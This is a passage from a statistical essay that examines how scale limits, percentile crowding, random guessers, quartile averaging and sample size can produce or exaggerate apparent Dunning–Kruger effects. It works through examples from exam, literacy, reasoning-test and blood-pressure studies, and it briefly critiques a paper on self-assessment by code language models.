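An error SD of 29.6 bends the curve enough but produces far too much scatter, since the actual differences had an SD of 13.0. Under the third version, the predictions of students with a grade of 40 would have an SD of about 26, even after the limits had cut off the largest errors. About 9% of those students would predict exactly 0, because the SD at the lower limit is zero. Magnus and Peresetsky had made the limits random because nobody predicts 0. Two other combinations of SDs that they mention avoid this problem and produce nearly the same curve, but they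 still need an error SD of 25 or 30.

The model has this trouble because the error SD must account for both the scatter and the bend. Maximum likelihood matches the scatter but misses the bend, while fitting the smooth curve matches the bend but misses the scatter. The obvious remedy is to let y\* rise by b points for each point of grade, instead of fixing b at 1. In the third version, the average prediction rises from 24.3 at a grade of 20 to 56.7 at a grade of 60, or about 0.8 points per point of grade. A straight line with b = 0.8 and ordinary errors of about 13 points would describe this range without limits. But Magnus and Peresetsky assume that b is 1 and never test it, even though the dispute is about whether b is below 1.

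Their random limits also include a psychological effect. With an SD of 31.3 at the upper limit, students whose y\* is above 100 report about 75 on average, while a student whose y\* is 99 reports 99. A 100-point scale alone would not make a very confident student report 75. Magnus and Peresetsky give the example of a brilliant student who usually scores 95 or 99 but predicts 85 or 90 because there is little room above. She could still predict 95, though, so her choice needs another explanation, such as caution.

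### Is the error random?

The model also assumes that, apart from the effect of the limits, students' errors are pure noise. An earlier study of the same course makes this doubtful. *Grade Expectations* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2018) tested whether information available before each exam, such as earlier grades and homework, predicted the errors of 592 students who took the course between 2011 and 2015. It did at all three exams. If students had used this information well, it would not have predicted their errors, so Magnus and Peresetsky concluded that the students' expectations were not rational.

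On the second exam, which the 2022 paper used, the difference was about 8 points lower for students who had handed in all of the recent homework than for otherwise similar students who had handed in none. Handing in homework was associated with better grades, but students didn't allow for this in their predictions. The difference was also about 3 points lower for women than for men with the same record.

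The results for past performance were mixed, so this is not clear support for Kruger and Dunning. At the second exam, a better grade in first-year statistics was associated with a lower difference, but a better grade in the first exam of the course was associated with a higher one. The 2018 analysis also left out predictions of 25 or less. Still, it's hard to call the errors in this course random when the same authors had found them partly predictable.

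Magnus and Peresetsky's estimates don't support their 2022 conclusion that the effect is real but "does not reflect human nature", since the limits of the scale explain little of the slope among typical students. But this doesn't show that weak students lacked insight. Students made their predictions with half of the exam still to come, so they couldn't know how lucky they would be in the second part. If the exam had a reliability of 0.8, test error alone would produce a slope of −0.2, about the same as the slope of the smooth curve between 20 and 60.

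And even where limits do create a slope, they do so only because people are uncertain about their scores.

### Checking for limit effects

Anyone drawing a difference plot can add the lines y − x = −x and y − x = 100 − x, which mark the edges of the band. On an ordinary scatter plot of estimates against scores, these edges are the horizontal lines at 0 and 100. Points crowded along an edge are a sign that the limit is cutting off estimates. If the points stay well inside the band and still slope downward, something other than the limits is probably causing the slope.

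Researchers can also count the estimates at or near each limit, separately for low, middle and high scorers. A margin of about 5 points is better than counting only exact zeros and hundreds, which would miss people who avoid the extremes. If 30% of high scorers estimate 95 or more, the ceiling probably matters. If only 1% do, cutting off high estimates can't have lowered the group's average much, though some people may still be choosing lower numbers out of caution.

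Another check is to divide a group's distance from each limit by the standard deviation of the differences. This standard deviation is taken from people with scores near the middle, because the limits reduce the spread near the ends. A group more than two standard deviations from both limits needs no correction.

The simplest check is to refit the line using only the middle scores, such as those between 30 and 70. Excluding people by score does not bias the line, because it describes the average estimate at each score, but excluding them by estimate would. If the slope was −0.4 for everyone and is still −0.4 in the middle range, the limits of the scale did not cause it. If the slope falls to near zero, the limits may well have caused it.

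## What happens where scores are crowded or scarce?

Two people who overestimate their scores by the same five points can have very different errors on a percentile chart, because percentile errors depend on score density, or how many people have scores near a given value. Density also affects how far to trust each part of a difference plot, since a trend line may be based on hundreds of people in the middle and only a handful at the ends.

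### Why ranks magnify small errors

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and an SD of 10. Someone who scored 70 but thinks she scored 75 will place herself at the 69th percentile instead of the 50th. Someone who scored 90 but thinks he scored 95 moves up by less than two percentile points. Her mistake takes her past 19% of the group, because so many people scored between 70 and 75. For small errors,

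error in percentile points ≈ 100 × density × error in score,

where density is the share of the group per point of score. It is about 0.040 at a score of 70 and 0.005 at 90.

The table shows what two kinds of error in score do to people's ranks, if everyone knows how the scores are distributed.

| Score | Percentile | Error in rank if everyone guesses 5 points too high | Average error in rank if half guess 10 too low and half 10 too high |
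|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 | +4.4 | +5.7 |
| 60 | 15.9 | +15.0 | +10.3 |
| 70 | 50.0 | +19.1 | 0 |
| 80 | 84.1 | +9.2 | −10.3 |
| 90 | 97.7 | +1.7 | −5.7 |

If people at every level overestimate their scores by 5 points on average, a difference plot shows a flat line in scores but a hump in percentiles. The last column matters more for the Dunning–Kruger effect. People there guess their scores correctly on average at every level, yet low scorers overestimate their rank and high scorers underestimate theirs. This happens because an error toward the crowded middle changes estimated rank more than an equal error away from it. Someone who scored 60 overestimates their rank by 34 percentile points if they guess 70, but underestimates it by only 14 if they guess 50.

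Short tests make the jumps in percentile rank larger. On the seven-question reasoning test in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, the group averages imply that 39 of the 169 people got one question right and 50 got two. If half of the people with the same score are counted as scoring lower, one correct answer puts a person at the 30th percentile, two at the 56th and three at the 82nd, so someone who miscounts her correct answers by one can misjudge her rank by 26 percentile points.

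Ranks also depend on who else took the test. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), which describes a test of students' understanding of flight physics, compares three groups of test takers. A student with 29 points would be a middle scorer in one group, a low scorer in another and a borderline high scorer in the third. She could judge her own work equally well in all three and still look unaware in one.

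### Are low performers harder to rank?

Krajč and Ortmann's *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?* (working paper 2007, journal article 2008) uses crowding to explain the Dunning–Kruger effect. Most participants in the original study were students at Cornell, which accepted 29% of its applicants. The paper argues that such students come from the upper tail of the talent distribution, where each higher level of talent has fewer people than the one below, so many students are crowded near the bottom of the university's range and a few are far above them. Grades don't help students much in judging their rank, since 40% of grades at Cornell were A's in 2000, up from 17.5% in 1965. An outstanding student can still tell that she is near the top, but an average one has to work out his rank from grades that look like everyone else's.

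Krajč and Ortmann's simplest example has 15 people at four skill levels: eight at level 1, four at level 2, two at level 3 and one at level 4. Everyone's impression of their own level is subject to the same random error of up to two levels in either direction. Because nobody can be below level 1 or above level 4, they drop the impossible errors and scale up the chances of the rest. A person at level 1 then has a 46% chance of being right, a 34% chance of guessing one level too high and a 20% chance of guessing two too high.

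The average perceived level in this example is 2.12, and the true average is 1.73. (The paper's text gives 3.26 and 2.88, which don't match its table, but the difference is about the same.) A version with 101 levels produced the full pattern, in which the least skilled overestimate themselves by much more than the most skilled underestimate themselves.

People at level 1 overestimate themselves because the scale has no lower level, so they can only err upward. Crowding doesn't cause this, since the third column below would be the same if there were eight people at every level.

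| True level | People | Average error in the example | Average error if people allow for crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +0.74 | +0.55 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.30 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.74 | −1.68 |

Crowding makes the errors lopsided only when researchers sort people into groups of equal size. The bottom quarter of the 15 people are all at level 1, so their average error is +0.74. The top quarter includes everyone at levels 3 and 4 and some people from level 2, and its average error is only −0.30. The result looks a lot like Kruger and Dunning's chart, even though everyone is equally bad at judging their level.

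The last column shows a problem with calling these "unbiased judgements based on biased information", as Krajč and Ortmann do. More than half of the people who think they are at level 2 are really at level 1, because level 1 has so many people. Those who knew this would lower their estimate to about 1.6. If everyone adjusted their estimates this way, the errors would be lopsided in the opposite direction, with the top performers furthest off. The explanation therefore assumes that people don't know how crowded the bottom is. That may well be true of new students at a selective university, but it is an extra assumption about psychology.

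Krajč and Ortmann suggested testing their account by giving people more information. *How to undo biased self-assessments* (Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin, 2009) reports one field experiment and one laboratory experiment that did this. Self-assessments improved, especially among the unskilled. This fits the idea that low performers lack information, though their self-assessments also had the most room to improve.

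*How unaware are the unskilled?* (Schlösser, Dunning and colleagues, 2013) tested the model more directly. Dunning and Kruger, who wrote the original paper, were both on the team, so they were defending their own explanation. Three studies checked whether data that show the effect have the distribution the model requires and, where they do, whether the model reproduces people's errors. The model failed to predict the misjudgements of poor performers but predicted those of top performers much better.

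Jansen and colleagues consider the account refuted because its assumptions don't match the data from 1999. The averages from the logic study also suggest a mismatch. The bottom quarter scored about 3.3 questions below the overall average and the top quarter about 4 above, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio would be 1 for a bell curve and about 1.6 for an exponential curve, a standard example of crowding at the bottom. But Schlösser's second test is more damaging than the first, because it shows that the model fails even where its assumptions hold, so a better sample wouldn't fix the problem.

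Crowding also doesn't easily explain errors in people's estimates of their scores, as opposed to their ranks. If someone who got two questions right thinks she got five, her error doesn't depend on how many classmates also got two. Confusion about other people would not explain why the bottom group on the reasoning test overestimated its own score so much.

### Few people at the end of the line

Where scores are scarce, a few people determine where the trend line goes. In Magnus and Peresetsky's statistics exam, only 14% of the 665 students had grades above 60, so about 93 people were spread over the top 40 points of the scale.

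Leverage measures how much pull one person has on a fitted line. It is the distance the line moves, at that person's score, when their estimate rises by one point:

leverage = 1 ÷ n + (score − average score)² ÷ sum of (score − average score)² for everyone.

In the opening five-person example, person E scored 100, 40 above the average. Her leverage is 1/5 + 1,600 ÷ 4,000 = 0.6. If she raised her estimate by 10 points, the line would rise by 6 points at her score, and the slope of the difference plot would go from −0.575 to −0.475. Person C scored exactly the average and has a leverage of 0.2. The same change in his estimate would lift the whole line by 2 points without changing its slope.

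With 665 students, no single student affects the line much, but the ends of the line are less certain than the middle. A confidence band shows this by marking the range of lines compatible with the data. The figures below assume that exam grades roughly follow a bell curve, in which case having 14% of grades above 60 implies an SD of about 18.7. They also assume that the differences scatter around the trend with an SD of 13 at every grade.

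| Grade | Students within 5 points | Leverage, compared with an average student | 95% band, straight line | 95% band, average of students within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 140 | 1.0 | ±1.0 | ±2.2 |
| 60 | 79 | 2.2 | ±1.5 | ±2.9 |
| 80 | 15 | 5.6 | ±2.3 | ±6.6 |
| 90 | 4 | 8.2 | ±2.8 | ±13 |

The band for the straight line stays fairly narrow even at 90, where there are about four students. This is misleading if the trend bends, because a straight-line fit assumes that the trend among the hundreds of students in the middle continues to the top, and the band doesn't account for that assumption being wrong. The estimates in the last column don't rely on this assumption, and they show how little we can learn from the students near 90 alone.

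Magnus and Peresetsky used lowess, a smoother that lets the trend bend. At each grade, it fits a short line to the nearest students, giving the closest ones the most weight, and then joins up the results. They set the bandwidth, which is the share of students in each fit, to 0.2, or 133 students. Around a grade of 40, the nearest 133 have grades from about 35 to 45, so the curve there describes students with similar grades. Around 80, they include everyone above about 55.

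A bandwidth of 0.05 would cut each fit to 33 students, and the fit at the upper end would span grades from about 70 to 90. The curve would follow real bends more closely, but it would also bend by chance, since each part would depend on a quarter as many students. No bandwidth can make up for the shortage of high grades. The only bends worth trusting are those that appear with each of two or three different bandwidths.

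The shortage of high grades doesn't fully explain why Magnus and Peresetsky's model of the scale's limits doesn't fit this curve at the top. At a grade of 80, the model predicts an average difference of about −2, but the curve is near −11. That nine-point gap is larger than the ±6.6 that chance could produce even for the 15 students closest to 80.

### Dots on top of dots

Whole-number scores also crowd the plot by placing many people at the same point. The reasoning test allows only eight scores and eight estimates, so its 169 people share at most 64 positions. Fifty of them scored 2, and their estimates averaged 4.94 with an SD of 0.98. If those estimates were roughly bell-shaped, about 19 people estimated 5, and they would all appear as a single dot at a difference of +3. One person who scored 2 and estimated 7 would get a dot of the same size. The plot then exaggerates the scatter, because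 rare combinations look as common as frequent ones.

The dots also form diagonal stripes. Everyone who estimates 5 has a difference of 5 minus their score, so their dots lie on a line with a slope of −1. The dots for people who estimate 6 lie on a parallel line one point higher. Stripes also appear on a 100-point scale because people round their estimates. Most say 70 or 75, and hardly anyone says 73. The stripes always have the same slope, even when the overall trend is flat, and readers can easily mistake their direction for the trend. On an ordinary scatter plot of estimates against scores, the same stripes are horizontal.

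Jitter separates overlapping dots by moving each one a small random distance. For whole-number scores, shifts of up to 0.3 in each direction keep neighbouring values apart. Researchers should calculate the differences and fit the line before adding jitter. If they jitter the scores first and then subtract them, they add test error to both axes, which steepens the slope slightly.

Transparent dots get darker where they overlap. If each dot is 10% opaque, five on the same spot are 41% opaque and 19 are 86% opaque. Fifty are 99.5% opaque and look the same as a hundred, so large data sets also need jitter or dots sized by the number of people.

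A histogram along the horizontal axis shows how many people have each score, so a reader can see that the right-hand end of a curve depends on very few people. One along the vertical axis shows how the differences between estimates and scores are spread. Rounding is visible in a histogram of the estimates themselves but not in one of the differences, because people who all estimate 70 have different scores.

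### Who gets the lowest scores?

A very low score doesn't necessarily mean very little skill. The lowest scorer who finished the test in *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* got seven points but skipped 20 questions. Other people answer every question without reading the test. Because few engaged participants score very low, even a small number of disengaged ones can dominate that end of the plot.

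Suppose engaged participants average 70% on a 25-question test, with an SD of 15 points, and disengaged participants guess at random among four options per question, averaging 25%. Guessers make up nearly half of those who score below 35% if they are 1% of all participants, and about four-fifths if they are 5%.

Nuhfer and Fleisher focused their 2026 study on this possibility. They had science literacy scores from 11,229 participants, each of whom gave one overall self-rating after finishing the test. The test had low stakes, so some participants had little reason to try. The researchers simulated another 11,229 people who guessed at random and compared them with the real participants using five categories of self-assessment accuracy. They concluded that at least 90% of the real participants had made a sincere effort, and that guessers could account for nearly all of those who grossly overestimated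 themselves.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. At most about 1,120 people would be disengaged. If they guessed on the test and also rated themselves at random from 0 to 100, about 45% would overestimate their scores by more than 30 points, and hardly any would underestimate by that much. Random answers alone would therefore produce up to about 500 gross overestimates.

But the result depends heavily on how guessers rate themselves:

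| Self-rating by someone who guesses every answer | Average difference | Share who overestimate by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from 0 to 100 | +25 | 45% |
| Always 50 | +25 | 21% |
| Always 75 | +50 | 99% |
| Always 25 | 0 | 0% |

The case in the last row is possible, because a student who clicked through the test knows that she did and may say so when asked how it went.

A simulation of this kind can show that random guessing is enough to produce the gross overestimates, but not that the people who made them were guessing. Someone who tried hard, scored 30% and sincerely believed she had scored 85% would produce the same pair of numbers. Kruger and Dunning were describing people like her, so removing everyone with a low score and a high rating would remove the effect by definition. To tell guessers from people who sincerely overestimate themselves, researchers need evidence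 that doesn't involve the self-rating, such as how long people spent on each question or whether they passed an attention check.

Guessers can't account for much of a steep slope either. If engaged participants had a flat difference plot, adding 5% who guessed and rated themselves at random would give it a slope of about −0.18. But if their slope were already −0.40, the same guessers would steepen it only to about −0.46.

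Nuhfer and Fleisher also reject a claim in the psychology literature that guessing weakens the effect, and say that it magnifies it. Either can happen, depending on the kind of guessing. Suppose two engaged students know exactly which answers they know and guess the rest from four options. One knows 20% of the answers and scores about 40%, while the other knows 80% and scores about 85%. If both report only what they know, the weaker student underestimates her score by 20 points and the stronger one by 5, so the plot slopes upward. Engaged people who guess only when stuck can therefore hide the effect, while people who guess at everything and rate themselves at random create it.

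The same example shows why low scorers can seem to lack insight. Half of the weaker student's correct answers were lucky guesses, compared with about 6% of the stronger student's. The weaker student is right to have no confidence in her guesses, but a researcher who checks whether confidence goes with correct answers will count this against her when the guesses are correct. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) investigated this problem in multiple-choice tests, where it affects low performers more than high ones, in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*. The chance-adjusted scale that McIntosh and colleagues used for their puzzles corrects the average score for lucky guesses but doesn't show which answers were lucky.

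Nuhfer and Fleisher also argue that the dual-burden account loses its support because significant numbers of low scorers knew they had done badly. This would refute a claim that all unskilled people are unaware, but Kruger and Dunning's claim was comparative. It depends on whether awareness is less common among low scorers than among high scorers. Nuhfer and colleagues had reported in 2017 that experts are better than novices at assessing themselves, which is closer to what Kruger and Dunning would expect.

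## What do group averages hide, and how large must groups be?

Many researchers publish only a chart of quartile averages, without each person's scores. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* calls comparing quartile averages the most common way to test for the effect.

The table shows what this averaging does to random numbers like those Gaze used, where scores and estimates are unrelated and each is spread evenly from 0 to 100.

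| Quarter | Range of scores | Average score | Average estimate | Average difference | Share who overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0–25 | 12.5 | 50 | +37.5 | 87.5% |
| Second | 25–50 | 37.5 | 50 | +12.5 | 62.5% |
| Third | 50–75 | 62.5 | 50 | −12.5 | 37.5% |
| Top | 75–100 | 87.5 | 50 | −37.5 | 12.5% |

From each quarter to the next, the average score rises by 25 points and the average difference falls by 25. The slope is −1, the same as for individuals, so averaging keeps the slope but removes the scatter. Individual differences correlate with scores at −0.71, while the four averages lie exactly on a straight line, so their correlation is −1. In the bottom quarter, the differences run from −25 to +100, but a chart of averages shows them as a single point at +37.5.

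The bottom group's overestimate also depends on how many groups the researcher makes. With k equal groups, it is 50 − 50 ÷ k points, which is 25 for halves, 37.5 for quarters and 45 for tenths. The bottom group will therefore look more overconfident in a study that reports tenths than in one that reports halves, even if the data are the same.

Each average also combines people with quite different expected errors. Someone who scored 0 overestimates by 50 points on average, and someone who scored 24 by 26, but both are in the group that averages +37.5. Someone who scored 26 overestimates by 24 on average, only 2 points less than someone who scored 24, but is in the group that averages +12.5.

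### Uneven quarters

Quarters contain equal numbers of people, but the outer two usually cover a wider range of scores. On a bell curve, each middle quarter is 0.67 standard deviations wide, and the outer quarters take in everything beyond. The quarters' average scores are 1.27 and 0.32 standard deviations below the overall average and 0.32 and 1.27 above it. Neighboring averages are therefore 0.95 standard deviations apart at either end but 0.65 apart in the middle. If a chart spaces the four groups evenly, a straight trend will look steeper at both ends. Percentile charts avoid this because every quarter covers 25 percentile points.

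Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, provide a large real example. They studied 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates who took a quiz on demography and population health. It had 20 multiple-choice questions and counted for 10% of the course grade. Afterwards, the students estimated their score out of 100 and rated how confident they were in that estimate, from 1 to 5. Standard deviations are in brackets:

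| Quarter | Students | Score | Estimate | Difference | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 174 | 46.8 (8.4) | 71.0 (11.4) | +24.1 (13.1) | 3.2 |
| Second | 166 | 64.3 (3.1) | 77.0 (10.4) | +12.7 (10.9) | 3.4 |
| Third | 180 | 75.7 (3.3) | 81.6 (10.0) | +5.9 (10.1) | 3.7 |
| Top | 133 | 88.8 (4.6) | 86.2 (8.3) | −2.6 (8.3) | 3.9 |

The average difference falls at a nearly constant rate as scores rise. It falls by 0.65 points per point of score from the bottom quarter to the second, 0.60 from the second to the third, and 0.65 from the third to the top. The total drop is 11.4 points over the first step but only 6.8 over the second, which could look as if self-knowledge improves fastest among the weakest students. However, scores also rise more over the first step, by 17.5 points compared with 11.4 over the second. Scores in the bottom quarter are more than two and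 a half times as spread out as those in either middle quarter. The top quarter is narrower than the bottom one, probably because nobody can score above 100.

The four groups are unequal in size because students with the same score go in the same group. On a 20-question quiz, scores presumably come in steps of five points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about 80 students share each score near the average, and all 80 have to fall on the same side of a cut-point.

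Shorter tests make this much worse. On the seven-question reasoning test in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, the four "quartiles" contain 41%, 30%, 22% and 7% of the participants. Everyone in the second group got two questions right, and everyone in the third got three. The bottom group, made up of people who got none or one right, overestimated their scores by 4.25 questions on average. Adding everyone who got two right would lower that average to 3.7. Limiting the group to people who got none right would raise it to about 4.8, assuming their estimates were similar to those of people who got one right.

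Researchers can make the groups equal in size by splitting up people with tied scores, but the split should be random. A spreadsheet that breaks ties by the next column may put the tied people with the lowest self-estimates into the lower group, which would make low scorers look less overconfident than they are.

### How precise is a group's average?

The standard error of an average is roughly how far it is likely to be from the true average, given that the researcher tested only some of the people who could have taken part:

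standard error = SD ÷ √(number of people).

The differences in the science literacy data that Nuhfer and colleagues analysed in 2017 have a standard deviation of 18.4 points. With that spread, groups of various sizes would have these standard errors:

| People in the group | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6 | ±9.8 |
| 64 | 2.3 | ±4.6 |
| 289 | 1.1 | ±2.1 |
| 1,154 | 0.5 | ±1.1 |

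A quarter of the 1,154 participants is about 289 people, whereas the bottom quartile in Kruger and Dunning's humour study had 16. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. An interval of ±5 points requires about 52 people in each group, and an interval of ±2 points requires about 325. These figures are slightly high, because differences usually vary less within a quarter than in the whole sample.

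Nuhfer and colleagues complain that quartile charts show patterns that look meaningful even when the data set is too small to be reliable. This is a good reason to distrust small gaps, such as a 5-point underestimate by a top quartile of 16 people, but not the humour study's main finding, that the bottom quartile overestimated its percentile by 46 points. Even if individual errors in that group had an SD of 30 points, the standard error of their mean would be only 7.5.

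Larger groups reduce random error, but they don't reduce the slope that is built into the plot. In the evenly spread random data from the start of this section, differences within a quarter have an SD of 29.8 points. The bottom quarter's average would therefore look like this:

| People in the bottom quarter | Expected average difference | Standard error | Distance from zero, in standard errors |
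|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +37.5 | 7.4 | 5 |
| 289 | +37.5 | 1.8 | 21 |
| 10,000 | +37.5 | 0.3 | 126 |

With 40,000 people in the study, the estimates would still contain no information about the scores. The result would be highly statistically significant only because a larger sample measures the built-in slope more precisely.

Small groups cause a different problem when researchers test for relations within them. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* divides wrong answers on the reasoning test into "intuitive" errors, which are the tempting answers the questions invite, and all others. Both kinds predicted overestimation in the bottom group of 70, but neither did in the top group of 12, and the paper concludes that these errors contribute to overestimation among low performers but not high ones. Twelve people are far too few to show that a relation is absent. The result was still not significant when the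 researchers added the third group, for a total of 49 people, but 37 of them had the same score.

The score also appears on both sides of this analysis. On a seven-question test, the score is 7 minus the errors, so

difference = estimate − 7 + intuitive errors + other errors.

Each extra error raises the difference by one question unless the person lowers their estimate. In the whole sample, each intuitive error raised the difference by 1.00 and each non-intuitive error by 0.84. So people lowered their estimates by about 0.16 of a question for each non-intuitive error and not at all for each intuitive one. We would expect this if intuitive errors are harder to notice, but the standard errors are 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence is slight.

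The number of points in a study matters as well as the precision of each one. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) subtracts actual from perceived performance for six AI language models answering multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Each language has between 90 and 1,000 questions, so most of the averages are fairly precise. The comparison between languages has 37 points, but the comparison between models has only six, and a correlation among six points must be stronger than 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Both comparisons have actual performance on both axes, and the paper does not correct for this, although it mentions regression toward the mean as a possible explanation. Some of its confidence scores are also rankings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so subtracting the share of correct answers from them has no clear meaning. The correlations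 it reports appear to relate performance to the gap between two measures of confidence instead of to overestimation. They are also identical for models and for languages, with a p-value that fits 37 points but not six.

### What the exam study's analysis of variance tests

Coutinho and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether the average gap between estimates and scores was the same in all four quarters. This test checks whether group averages differ by more than expected from the variation within the groups. It produces a ratio, F, which is about 1 when the groups have the same true average. They got an F of 169.

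This is very strong evidence that the gap varied. If every student had overestimated by about 10.7 points, the class average, F would have been close to 1. Like the usual test of a difference plot's slope, this test checks whether b is 1, not whether students were guessing at random.

If we replaced the students' estimates with random numbers that had the same average and spread, F would be about 300, well above the real value. So a large F is not evidence that weak students know less about their own scores than strong students do.

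A second analysis in the same paper does test for random guessing. It compares only the quarters' average estimates, which rise from 71.0 to 86.2, and gives an F of 64. Random estimates would give an F of about 1, so the students had some idea of how they had done.

Dividing the class into quarters adds very little to what a few figures for the whole class already show. Scores averaged 67.8 with an SD of 16, estimates averaged 78.5 with an SD of 11.5, and the correlation between them was 0.49. So

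b = 0.49 × 11.5 ÷ 16 = 0.35,

and the difference plot has a slope of −0.65. A straight line with that slope through the overall averages predicts the four average differences:

| Quarter | Predicted from the whole class | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | +24.3 | +24.1 |
| Second | +13.0 | +12.7 |
| Third | +5.6 | +5.9 |
| Top | −2.9 | −2.6 |

All four predictions are within about 0.3 points of the observed group averages. The bottom quarter's 24-point overestimate is large, but we would expect it from general optimism and a single slope for the whole class. The averages show no extra error among the weakest students.

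### Large errors that cancel out

An average near zero can mean that everyone is accurate or that large errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a paper reports both the average difference and the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, readers can separate the two:

average overestimate = (average size + average difference) ÷ 2.

Overestimated points are averaged over everyone in the group, including students who didn't overestimate. In the top quarter of the exam study, the average size of the differences, ignoring sign, was 6.9 points, and the average difference was −2.6. Overestimates therefore contributed 2.1 points per student and underestimates 4.8. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 37% of these students overestimated, even though the group underestimated on average. In the bottom quarter, the average size was 24.5 and the average difference was 24.1, so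 underestimates contributed only 0.2 points per student, and nearly everyone overestimated.

Error bars on a chart of averages can hide how much individuals vary. Coutinho and colleagues drew bars showing standard errors, which are about 0.9 points for the bottom quarter's estimates, but individual estimates in that quarter had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) illustrates the difference with men's and women's heights. A large sample can give a very precise average height for each group, even though heights within each group vary a lot.

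In the science literacy study, the 371 undergraduate men overestimated their scores by 5.0 points on average, while the 664 women underestimated theirs by 0.3. If both groups have an SD of 18.4, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 points, so a gap of 5.3 is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 16 men and 16 women, the standard error would be 6.5, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. Even in the full sample, if we picked one man and one woman at random, the man would have the higher difference (estimate minus actual score) only about 58% of the time, so sex is a poor guide to whether a particular student is overconfident.

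In the full sample of 1,154, the average difference was only 1.2 points, but nearly a quarter of the participants were wrong by more than 20:

| Difference | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Overestimated by more than 30 points | 5.3% |
| Overestimated by more than 20 points (including those above) | 13% |
| Within 15 points | 66.2% |
| Underestimated by more than 20 points | 10.3% |

Nuhfer and colleagues based these boundaries on the professors in the sample, about 80% of whom rated themselves within 15 points of their score. Judging by these figures, most people are reasonably accurate. Comparison with chance gives this some support, since two random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would be within 15 points of each other only 28% of the time. A tougher comparison is a group in which everyone gives the same self-rating, close to the average score. If the sample's self-ratings and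 scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, roughly half of that group would be within 15 points even if they knew nothing about their own performance.

Nuhfer and colleagues conclude that only about 5% of people deserve to be called "unskilled and unaware of it". That figure is a percentage of everyone, including the skilled. The 5.3% who overestimated by more than 30 points, about 61 people, must all have scored below 70, because nobody can rate themselves above 100%. The average score was 73.6. If all 61 were in the bottom quarter, they would make up 21% of it. The distribution does show that most people are not wildly overconfident, but we would need the same table for each level of score to find out how common large overestimates are among low scorers.

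### Confidence in a wrong estimate

Coutinho and colleagues collected the confidence ratings to find out whether weak students know that their estimates are unreliable. Average confidence was 3.2 in the bottom quarter and 3.9 in the top quarter, which suggests that weak students do know this to some degree.

When the researchers then looked within each quarter, the result seemed to reverse. In the top quarter, students whose estimates were further from their scores were less confident in those estimates. In the bottom two quarters, such students were more confident. Coutinho and colleagues take this as support for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, because only the strong students seemed to sense when their estimates were off.

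But both results could have a simpler explanation. In every quarter, students who gave higher estimates were more confident in them. Nearly everyone in the bottom quarter overestimated, so higher estimates there were usually less accurate. Most students in the top quarter probably underestimated, so higher estimates there were usually more accurate. The link between confidence and higher estimates would therefore be enough to make confidence rise with error in the bottom quarter and fall with error in the top quarter, even if no student in either quarter could tell how accurate their estimate was.

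The rest of the data fit this rule quite well. In the top quarter, the estimates explained 44% of the variation in confidence, while the size of the error explained only 11%. The rule could also account for the gap in average confidence between quarters. Within quarters, confidence rose by 0.03 to 0.07 for each extra point of estimate. The top quarter's estimates averaged 15 points higher than the bottom quarter's, and its confidence averaged 0.7 higher. That is about 0.05 per point, which is within the same range.

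## Would a different horizontal axis solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to put something other than the score on the horizontal axis. Medical statisticians use the same plot to compare a new instrument with a standard one, where the standard reading replaces the score and the new reading replaces the estimate. They have argued for decades about what should go on the horizontal axis.

*Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) compares two systolic blood pressure readings from each of 200 people, one taken from the arm by the standard method and one from the finger by the new method. The finger readings were 4.3 mm Hg higher on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 14.6 mm Hg. A clinic that wants to switch methods needs to know whether this error is the same for people with low and high blood pressure.

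Bland and Altman proved that a plot against the standard reading is a poor way to find out. If the two methods have equal spreads, the difference has a correlation of −√((1 − r) ÷ 2) with the standard reading, as it does for self-estimates. The finger and arm readings had a correlation of 0.83, so the plot would show a correlation of −0.29 even if the finger method's error had nothing to do with blood pressure. The real correlation was weaker because the finger readings varied more than the arm readings. The slopes in the last column follow from the published variances:

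| Horizontal axis | Correlation with the difference | 95% interval | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reading (standard) | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Average of the two | +0.17 | 0.03 to 0.30 | +0.11 |
| Finger reading (new) | +0.44 | 0.32 to 0.54 | +0.25 |

All three correlations are statistically significant, but they don't all have the same sign. Plotting against the average, as Bland and Altman recommend, suggests that the finger method's error rises slightly with blood pressure.

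A later paper, *Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003), explains the reasoning without formulas. Both readings contain random error. If someone's standard reading is too high by chance, her point moves right and down on a plot against the standard, just as a lucky exam score does. If her new reading is too high, her point moves right and up on a plot against the new reading. The average contains both errors, so the two effects cancel if the errors are equally large. Bland and Altman simulated 100 people, each with two equally accurate readings. The difference between the readings had a correlation of −0.31 with the first reading, +0.21 with the second and only −0.06 with the average.

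### When does the average work?

The covariance of the difference with the average is

cov(y − x, (x + y) ÷ 2) = ½ × [cov(x, y) + var(y) − var(x) − cov(x, y)] = ½ × [var(y) − var(x)].

Dividing by the variance of the average gives

slope = 2 × [var(y) − var(x)] ÷ [var(x) + var(y) + 2cov(x, y)].

The slope is zero only if the estimates and scores are equally spread out. Bland and Altman expect equal spread, and a correlation of at least 0.7, from two instruments that measure the same thing over a wide range. Self-estimates often meet neither condition. In Coutinho and colleagues' exam study, the estimates had an SD of 11.5, the scores had an SD of 16, and the correlation was 0.49. Even in the science literacy study, the correlation was only 0.60.

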